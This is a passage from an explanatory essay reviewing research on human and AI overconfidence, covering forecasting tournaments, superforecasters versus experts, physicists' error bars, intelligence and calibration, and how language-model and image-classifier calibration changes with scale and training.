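A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve, which suggests that few of them had simply been improving faster than their ratings showed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players judged themselves accurately. Ratings contain some luck, so a player on a bad run will look overconfident even if she has judged her long-run ability correctly. This may explain part of the difference between weak and strong players, though it can't easily explain why players as a whole rated themselves too highly.

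In an earlier field study, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to forecast how they would finish relative to the other players. Both groups were too optimistic. The poker players' forecasts were otherwise no better than random guesses, while the chess players' forecasts helped predict who would do well. Chess players know far more about their opponents' ability, and luck matters less in chess. These advantages seem to have made the chess players' forecasts more informative without removing their optimism.

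In *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, the psychologist David Dunning told the Association for Psychological Science that he thinks overconfidence is inevitable but that people who are aware of it can manage it. The chess results support his view that it is inevitable. They don't rule out a role for feedback, however, because a rating measures how well someone plays, not how well she judges her play. A player who loses can blame the clock, a cold or one careless move, whereas a weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a day that stays dry gets a bad score for that estimate.

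### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of how people forecast when they receive such scores began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, launched a forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed 494,552 of the volunteers' forecasts on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Forecasters could update their probabilities at any time, and they saw their Brier scores and rankings as questions closed.

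Moore and colleagues put the overconfidence at about 3%. The gap between the overall averages was slightly smaller, with forecasters 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and right 63.3% of the time. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training included a warning about overconfidence, instructions to look at how often similar events had happened before, and a short test with feedback on people's confidence.

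| Condition | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(The last column doesn't always match the other two exactly because of rounding.)

Training about halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect lasted for the rest of the year. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence, though accuracy also rose a little. Working in a team improved accuracy more than it changed confidence.

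The most extreme forecasts were the least reliable. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Certainty was especially unreliable soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the most left to learn.

Moore and colleagues compare these volunteers with the meteorologists of the 1970s, whose Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13. The volunteers averaged 0.14 in the last week before a question closed. This comparison makes the volunteers look somewhat better than they were, because Brier scores also depend on how predictable the events are, and many questions are nearly settled by the last week. But the volunteers' stated probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies earlier, except at the extremes.

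Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question, and those ratings had no strong relation to accuracy or calibration. People with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one, although calibration improved within each year. They may have learned most of what they could in their first months, or feedback may have helped less than other features of the tournament. Everyone could see scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of using volunteers who enjoyed forecasting, or of a website that made them divide 100% among all the possible outcomes.

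The questions were also of a fairly familiar kind. The agency chose events it thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, generally within a year, and most had some precedent. Good calibration on hundreds of such questions is strong evidence that a forecaster will be well calibrated on similar ones.

### Superforecasters against experts

Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, according to Kokotajlo, so luck alone can't explain their success. He also notes that intelligence was one of several traits that correlated with accuracy, along with open-mindedness and time spent on the questions.

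Many people have since repeated the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb, 2022) traces the claim to a study that did not test superforecasters separately. The study compared a betting market among analysts with the project's best method for combining forecasts, which drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as the superforecasters. When volunteers used a betting market too, they did about as well as the analysts. Yagudin and colleagues found few sound comparisons of forecasters with experts, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed similarly.

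The Forecasting Research Institute has since made a more direct comparison, on subjects where the past is a poorer guide. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

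| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
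| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

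The experts in AI and climate technology both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, in which case the AI experts' greater accuracy is weaker evidence of insight than it seems. Or the AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Two fields are too few to decide between these explanations.

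Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

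The institute also found that the participants who were most accurate on these questions did not differ from the others in their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy over three years therefore helps little in choosing between experts who disagree about unprecedented events.

### Four surprises with one cause

It is tempting to conclude from the AI results that superforecasters are badly calibrated on new technology. If the four outcomes had been independent, and the superforecasters' probabilities had been right, the chance of all four happening would have been

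0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' probabilities give about 1 in 500. On these figures, the results would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65.

But the outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on how fast large AI models would improve, much as the hundred plans in the previous section all depended on one assumption. If a forecaster correctly gives very fast progress a 10% chance, then one time in ten a single surprise will make her seem to have made four terrible forecasts.

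If the four outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one. That is 2.3% on the superforecasters' numbers and 8.6% on the experts', so the results would favour the experts by a factor of less than 4. The true factor is probably between 4 and 65, because the tests measured different skills but the same companies were improving the same models. Even a 2.3% chance is low enough to suggest that the superforecasters underestimated AI. This result doesn't show how they would do on the next new technology, and on climate technology they erred in the opposite direction. Measuring calibration on such questions would require outcomes from many technologies whose progress doesn't share a cause.

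### Physicists and their error bars

The record is longer in physics, where researchers have repeatedly measured quantities such as the speed of light and stated the uncertainty of each measurement. Later methods have been precise enough to show how large the errors were. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors, much as people do in psychologists' experiments. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792, so his error was about four times his stated uncertainty.

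These scientists were able people working at the centre of their own field. They could detect random error by repeating a measurement, but repetition could not reveal a flaw in the method, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was too low largely because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists then calculated other constants from his result, so here too several errors had one cause.

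David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) is much broader, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and other fields. If scientists' errors followed the usual bell curve, two results would almost never differ by five times their stated uncertainty. Bailey found that such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common as a bell curve would imply. He also found that medical researchers judged their uncertainty about as well as physicists did, even though physics has more exact theories.

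Physicists eventually get excellent feedback, but it may take decades. By then they have usually moved on to a new method with different flaws, and the size of their last error is only a rough guide to the size of the next.

### Feedback, field and talent

Working in one's own field explains little of this pattern. Tetlock's experts gained little from it, and physicists who knew their instruments better than anyone else still made their error bars too small. Talent doesn't explain it well either. Superforecasters earned their title by being accurate, but the AI results surprised them more than they surprised the experts. Top chess players judge themselves well, but they probably also have the least room for wishful thinking, since few players are rated far above them.

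Feedback fits the evidence better. The two groups with the best calibration, weather forecasters and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, both gave many explicit probabilities and saw prompt results. But the chess players show that frequent feedback isn't enough if it scores something other than the person's confidence, and the St Louis forecasters show how narrow its benefits can be. The groups also differ in what they were predicting. Rain is easier to predict than revolutions, and people can be more impartial about it than about themselves. Feedback is still the best explanation, but it is unproven because none of these studies gave some people years of scores and withheld them from others.

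An experiment within Friedman's survey comes closest to a direct test. He showed a random group of officials a chart of how overconfident earlier officials had been, which took them two minutes to read. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from being more cautious. People can evidently learn something from other people's mistakes without first making their own. But the officials who saw the chart would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

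The advice worked because the new officials took the same kind of survey as the earlier officials and erred in the same direction. The same advice would have made the underconfident Canadian analysts' forecasts worse. Someone facing a new kind of question may know that her confidence is probably wrong but not whether to raise or lower it.

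## Whether more intelligent people are better calibrated

More intelligent people seem to be somewhat better calibrated on questions with well-known base rates, but intelligence does little to help them see their own biases. Psychologists have measured both ability and overconfidence in the same people, which directly tests McCluskey's claim that calibration is not highly correlated with capability. The results are hard to interpret because the usual way of measuring overconfidence can make intelligent people look better calibrated than they are.

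### Forecasts of politics, money and survival

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's volunteers made about 199 events over two years. The better forecasters tended to have higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new abstract problems), to know more about politics, and to be more willing to weigh evidence against their own views. But a forecaster's score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so the link with intelligence may come mostly from more intelligent people knowing more. The volunteers were also more intelligent than the general population, and a sample with few people of lower intelligence tends to understate how much intelligence matters.

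*Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) used a much larger and more representative sample, of 36,312 people in the UK. Between 2009 and 2021, they said each year in a household survey whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time. They also took tests of memory, verbal fluency, reasoning and arithmetic. Dawson compared their expectations with the change in their household income after inflation, counting any change of up to 5% as no change. Compared with the least able people, the most able were 22% more likely to predict correctly, 35% less likely to be too optimistic and 53% more likely to be too pessimistic.

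People's expectations were right only 31% of the time. Shuffling the answers at random among the respondents would still have left about 29% right. Accuracy was low partly because 63% of the answers were "about the same", while only 23% of incomes stayed within 5%. A person who gives that answer because a rise and a fall look equally likely will be counted wrong in either case. Nobody stated a probability, so the results are better evidence of the direction of people's errors than of their calibration.

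A later study by Dawson, *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), does use probabilities. In it, 3,946 people over 50 in England estimated their chances of living to certain ages. Dawson compared the estimates with official life tables, after allowing for differences in health and lifestyle. People with higher IQs made smaller errors, and their estimates were less noisy. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that the errors of the bottom 2.5% by IQ were more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5%. Dawson found the same pattern when comparing people by genetic variants linked to IQ. Children inherit these variants from their parents at random, so the comparison is a little like an experiment and suggests that intelligence is at least part of the cause.

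This is good evidence that intelligence helps with a familiar kind of question. People have seen others grow old and die, and an intelligent person is more likely to know roughly how long people live. But the study measures how close people came to the base rate, and that measure can't be applied to a problem with no precedent, which has no base rate.

Laboratory tests show a weaker link. In *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments* (2002), Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues gave 520 people many ability tests. They found only a relatively small correlation between how accurate people were and how far off their confidence was.

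### Why able people can look better calibrated than they are

Researchers usually measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's accuracy from her confidence. This measure can correlate with ability even if nobody in the sample knows anything about her own skill. For example, if Dora and Eve give every answer 75% confidence, whatever the test, the one who scores lower will appear more overconfident.

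| Test | Dora's accuracy | Eve's accuracy | Dora's overconfidence (percentage points) | Eve's overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65% | 40% | 10 | 35 |
| Easy | 95% | 80% | −20 | −5 |

Dora looks less overconfident than Eve on both tests only because she gets more answers right. Her confidence is closer to her accuracy than Eve's is on the hard test, but further from it on the easy test, where Dora is underconfident. A researcher who used only the hard test might conclude that Dora is better at judging what she knows.

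In general, if confidence and accuracy both vary from person to person but have nothing to do with each other, then

correlation of accuracy with overconfidence = −s_A / √(s_A² + s_C²)

where s_A is the standard deviation of accuracy and s_C that of confidence. If the two vary equally, the correlation is −0.71. That looks like strong protection from intelligence, in a sample of people with no self-knowledge at all. (Comparisons of AI models that differ in accuracy have the same problem.)

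People may overestimate their scores less because they score higher, rather than because they know themselves better. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, gave 381 people abstract visual puzzles and asked them how many they had solved. More open-minded people overestimated their scores less (r = −0.15) because they had solved more of the puzzles, and their estimates were no lower than other people's.

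Dawson's financial measure likewise subtracts what happened from what people expected. If more able people see their incomes rise more often, they will look more pessimistic even if they give the same answers as everyone else. Dawson adjusted for other differences between people, which may remove some of this effect.

Calibration also depends on the choice of questions, and the same group of people can be well calibrated on one short test and badly overconfident on another. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, gave 302 people two six-question tests. On the numeracy test, people thought they had got 3.3 questions right on average, which matched their actual score. The other test used trick questions, such as what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. (The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second.) On that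 test, people thought they had got 4.4 right on average but had got only 2.8.

Trick questions are hard to judge because they don't feel difficult. In the experiments reported in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people who got trick questions wrong were as confident as people who got general-knowledge questions right. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers pick questions at random from a natural setting instead of choosing tricky ones. This is reassuring about everyday judgement, but less so about unfamiliar problems, because a reasoner can't tell in advance how many of them will be tricky.

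Measures of discrimination have these problems too. Rahnev (2024) examined 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their performance. Many depended strongly on how good people were at the task, and people's scores often changed a lot when they took the same test again. Unstable scores make real correlations look weaker than they are. If the true correlation with intelligence were 0.5, but the measure had a retest reliability of 0.2 and the IQ test one of 0.9, researchers would expect to see a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.21.

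### Confidence on a task that nobody has practised

Binnendyk and Pennycook avoided the problem with a task on which skill makes almost no difference. They showed participants ten distorted images for a fraction of a second each and asked which of two things each image showed, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. Someone who guessed would get five right on average, and participants got about 5.9. Participants then estimated how many more they had got right than they would have by guessing.

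The task is also the closest test of human confidence in an unfamiliar situation, since few people can have done anything like it and they received no feedback. In a group of 302, people estimated on average that they had scored 1.8 above chance, about twice the actual average of 0.9. People with higher estimates did not score higher, with a correlation of −0.17 in that group and −0.02 in another group of 499. Ten near-guesses depend mostly on luck, so even someone who knew her ability perfectly couldn't have predicted her score. But she could have noticed that she was nearly guessing and estimated a score close to chance.

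People who gave higher estimates were more likely to believe conspiracy theories (r = 0.34) and tended to be worse at telling true headlines from false ones (r = −0.28). In a separate group, more open-minded people tended to give lower estimates (r = −0.24), but a preference for effortful thinking was almost unrelated to the estimates (r = −0.02). None of these is a measure of intelligence, so the results don't show whether more intelligent people would have been more cautious.

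A small change in the question can reverse the error. Li and colleagues used the same kind of images with 242 people but asked them to estimate their total score out of ten, after explaining that guessing would give five. On average, people estimated 4.4, which is worse than guessing, but they actually scored 6.5. People seem to have had no settled view of how well they were doing on such a strange task, so the wording of the question strongly affected their answers.

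Ordinary tests may show a milder version of the same problem. *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?* reports that older adults were within ten percentage points of perfect calibration on a test of knowledge built up over a lifetime, but much more overconfident on abstract puzzles. The puzzles may have been less familiar to them, or just harder.

### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

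If some people are overconfident about everything, their record on ordinary tasks should predict how they will judge a new one. Psychologists disagree about this, partly because they study different kinds of overconfidence. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes three: overestimation, such as thinking you got five quiz questions right when you got three; overplacement, which is wrongly thinking you did better than other people; and overprecision, which is being too sure that you know the truth.

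Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) argue in *Individual differences in overconfidence* that all three share a stable core. They accept that correlations between single measures are modest, but they found clear and lasting differences between people when they analysed many measures together. The differences remained when they chose tasks where accuracy on one was only weakly related to accuracy on the others, so a single area of skill can't explain them.

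Li and colleagues are more doubtful. Their 381 participants, all baseball fans, solved the puzzles, forecast baseball games and guessed strangers' weights from photographs. The average correlation between tasks was 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement, so overestimation on one task accounts for little more than 1% of the variation on another. Overprecision looked much more stable, with a correlation of 0.68, but it was measured in only one way. When they used four methods to ask people in the image experiment how sure they were of their estimates, the results correlated at only 0.11 on average. In a simulation of people whose beliefs were consistent but whose answers were as noisy as the participants', the average correlation was 0.46.

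For an earlier paper, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, Li and colleagues ran an experiment with Binnendyk and Pennycook, who think some people are overconfident in general. The two teams agreed on the tests in advance. They gave 942 American adults several tasks on which performance was meant to be random. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li and colleagues have since cautioned that asking about confidence in the same way every time may have inflated the correlations.

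The evidence that people have a stable level of confidence is stronger than the evidence that they have a stable gap between confidence and accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes* notes that people with higher cognitive ability tend to be more confident across many kinds of task. On most tasks, their accuracy justifies that confidence. But if they bring the same confidence to an unfamiliar task on which their ability doesn't help, they will be more overconfident than everyone else.

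### The bias blind spot

People who knew they were prone to overconfidence could correct for it. But people tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In two studies reported in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found blind spots for many well-known biases. None of these blind spots was smaller in people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything they were larger.

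A *New Yorker* article took this to mean that more intelligent people are more biased. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that West and colleagues say most biases are weaker in more intelligent people. An intelligent person who thinks she is less biased than average may therefore be right, and her larger blind spot doesn't prove that she knows herself less well. Still, West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

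Intelligence also gives little protection against myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. When people list arguments about an issue, they tend to give more for their own side than against it, and Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that more intelligent people do this about as much as others. This matters when someone judges her own plan, because she has usually already chosen it and wants it to work.

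### Training in one field and testing in another

Feedback can make people better calibrated, but the improvement may not carry over to a new subject. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering at the University of Adelaide. Participants first answered 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the answers. The researchers then sent 27 of them a document that explained calibration, showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. The other 27 received nothing. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering.

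Before the training, the trained group's ranges contained the right answer only 42% of the time. Afterwards this rose to 59% on general knowledge, still well short of 80%. On petroleum questions it was about 50%, almost the same as the untrained group's figure. The training apparently did not transfer to the students' own field, even though the questions had the same format and came straight afterwards.

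The result is ambiguous because the trained group's 50% was higher than its starting score of 42%, which could mean that about half of the benefit transferred. The groups were also small, and 72% of the untrained group had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the training document into the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues review earlier experiments, which found that training partly carried over to similar tasks but not to dissimilar ones.

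Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students didn't recognise that the lesson applied to the new questions. A more intelligent person might be better at recognising when a lesson applies, but the experiment didn't measure intelligence.

### Minds far outside the human range

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and good calibration is 0.2 after removing the effects of accuracy. If the relationship is linear, people three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in calibration. A randomly chosen person of average intelligence would be better calibrated than a randomly chosen member of that group about one time in three. McCluskey's claim would then be right for choosing between human advisers.

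But a weak correlation among people doesn't show that much greater intelligence would have little effect. In a group of minds whose intelligence varied ten times as much as people's does, the correlation would be about 0.9 if each extra step in intelligence still brought the same small gain in calibration and other causes of variation in calibration stayed the same size. The same data can therefore support the view that a superhuman mind would be very well calibrated.

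The human data don't show that calibration would keep improving at the same rate as intelligence rises above the human range. The gains might stop once a reasoner knows the relevant base rates, which would fit Dawson's survival results. They might also grow, if a sufficiently able mind could examine its own errors in ways that people can't. Human overconfidence also has causes that another kind of mind might lack. Dawson describes research suggesting that people stay optimistic partly because it makes them feel better, and that they take good news into account more readily than bad. An AI system might lack the emotional motive, though its training could reward confidence for other reasons.

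The size of the gain probably also depends on the task. In these studies, intelligence most clearly improved estimates of survival, where people can learn the right answer from other people's lives. It did little to reduce people's bias towards their own side, and people estimating their chances in an unprecedented conflict must judge their own side with no record to consult. Extrapolating from the survival results could therefore predict excellent calibration on life expectancy and still be wrong about such a conflict, however intelligent the mind.

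## Language models' confidence in their answers as models grow

AI models differ in ability far more than people do, so comparing them is a more direct way to check whether calibration keeps improving with ability. Larger language models usually get better calibration scores than smaller ones. But much of the improvement comes from answering more questions correctly, which can raise the score even if the model's confidence never changes.

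### How later training changed an early result

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early study, found that larger models were better calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format. In one test, a model was given a question and a proposed answer, such as "Who was the first US president?" and "George Washington", and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was its confidence. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was quite well calibrated on this test.

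That model was trained only to predict text, which rewards accurate probabilities. Versions trained further with human feedback were very poorly calibrated. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. On a true-or-false question, this correction turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Since a single divisor was enough, the extra training had probably exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

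These models are long out of date, and developers now do much more post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes post-training as reducing how many falsehoods a model makes up but worsening its calibration.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most training and testing rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing raises a model's average score even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost three points, answering would raise the score only when that chance was above 75%. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't score any confidence the model states, so it doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

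In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems. One version of the training rewarded right answers but not accurate confidence. The larger model's accuracy on new maths problems rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) got worse, rising from 0.137 to 0.162.

The training raised the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 54.0% to 59.9%, but it also raised the model's ECE from 0.248 to 0.400. A model with the same accuracy that claimed to be certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.401. The model's AUROC fell from 0.626 to 0.503, almost exactly chance, which means its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

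### How accuracy alone improves the score

In most comparisons, though, the more accurate model has the better calibration score. Part of the reason is the effect that made Dora look less overconfident than Eve when both gave every answer 75%. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a fraction a of them right, all of its answers fall into one group, so

ECE = |a − q|

If two models always give 95% confidence, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0.35 and 0.05. The second model gets a better score even though neither varies its confidence. The Brier score has the same problem. For a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a, it equals q² + a(1 − 2q), which gives 0.36 for the first model and 0.09 for the second.

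Small language models behave much like this. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are based on popular misconceptions. The models came from three families, of which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had the widest range of sizes.

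| Qwen2.5 model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

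On ARC, ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. Shen explains that the larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that hardly changed. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions.

The largest Qwen model was more confident than the smallest. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so on ARC the smallest model's average confidence was at most 83% and the largest model's was at least 89%. The improvement in ECE therefore came entirely from higher accuracy.

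The gain in AUROC was smaller but more genuine. The smallest models were close to chance, while the largest had some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. This ability was not reliable across model families. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was only 0.509, which is close to chance.

If a model's confidence barely changes with difficulty, good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Shen used ARC to choose confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models Shen tested this way exceeded that limit. The largest Qwen model exceeded it by only 1.3 percentage points, but Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters exceeded it by 29.6, so about half of its accepted answers were wrong.

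Rescaling a model's confidence can bring it closer to the model's average accuracy without doing much to separate right answers from wrong ones. After Shen adjusted the smallest Gemma model's scores using 200 questions with known answers, its ECE on ARC fell from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time and its AUROC was 0.516, so its new confidence was about as useful as Ben's forecasts of a 50% chance of rain every day.

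All of these models are small enough to run on a laptop. The best current models are far more capable, and their confidence may vary more with the difficulty of the question. Shen's results are therefore strong evidence that ECE can mislead, but weaker evidence about how the best models behave.

### Comparing models at the same accuracy

A fairer comparison would remove the effect of accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tried three ways of doing this:

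- **Matching by question.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This usually left more than three-quarters of the questions.
- **Matching by overall accuracy.** They kept every question but gave the more accurate model's wrong answers extra weight. To bring a model from 90% accuracy down to 60%, each right answer counts as two-thirds of an answer and each wrong one as four.
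- **Matching by candidate answer.** They collected the answers that both models had given and asked each model to judge all of them, including the other model's.

The second method can reverse a ranking. Suppose a large model assigns 95% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones, while a small model assigns 90% and 70%.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
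| Brier score on its own answers | 0.083 | 0.202 |
| Brier score after matching at 60% accuracy | 0.326 | 0.202 |

Before matching, the large model scores better because it makes few mistakes. Matching shows that it is far too confident when it does make one.

Yang and colleagues compared small and large versions of three families of open models: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They also compared models reasoning at length before answering with the same models reasoning little or not at all. The questions came from five sets covering facts, science and logic. Yang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by using the true-or-false method from 2022, and by asking each question ten times and counting how often the answer stayed the same.

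Across 40 comparisons, the greater a model's advantage in accuracy over another, the lower its expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67 between the differences in accuracy and ECE. Matching reversed many of the calibration rankings. Between small and large models, it reversed 0% to 53% of them, depending on the measure and the kind of matching, and a little over a third on average across the methods. Between models with and without long reasoning, it reversed up to 65%.

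Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points, as we would expect if accuracy was distorting the original scores. Claims about very large gains in ability are therefore the least reliable.

However, matching can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. A model that gives 90% to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if a researcher reweights its answers to an accuracy of 60%, its ECE becomes 0.30. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that the larger model is worse calibrated on the questions it actually answered, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that larger models are badly calibrated. Matching estimates how well calibrated a model would be if it made more mistakes but remained just as confident in its right and wrong answers as before.

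A model could fail on unfamiliar problems in that way, but a good one might detect the change and lower its confidence. Researchers can't test this by reweighting old answers. They have to give the model new kinds of problems, which they have done most thoroughly with image classifiers.

### Image models and unfamiliar pictures

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a modern image classifier was more accurate than an old one but much more overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether this held for newer designs. On ordinary photographs, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same design. But on blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged pictures, the larger models were better calibrated for most designs.

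Part of this gain could again come from accuracy, since the larger models were also more accurate on damaged pictures. But accuracy can't explain all of the results. In the best designs, calibration worsened so slowly that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy would usually matter more in practice. Calibration could worsen that slowly only if average confidence fell nearly as fast as accuracy. These models seem to have become less confident on unfamiliar pictures, while the small language models in Shen's study largely failed to become less confident on harder questions.

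Minderer and colleagues also found that changing the number of groups used to calculate ECE could make more accurate models look worse calibrated instead of better, even though the predictions were the same. When each group has few predictions, chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise ECE, but less for more accurate models.

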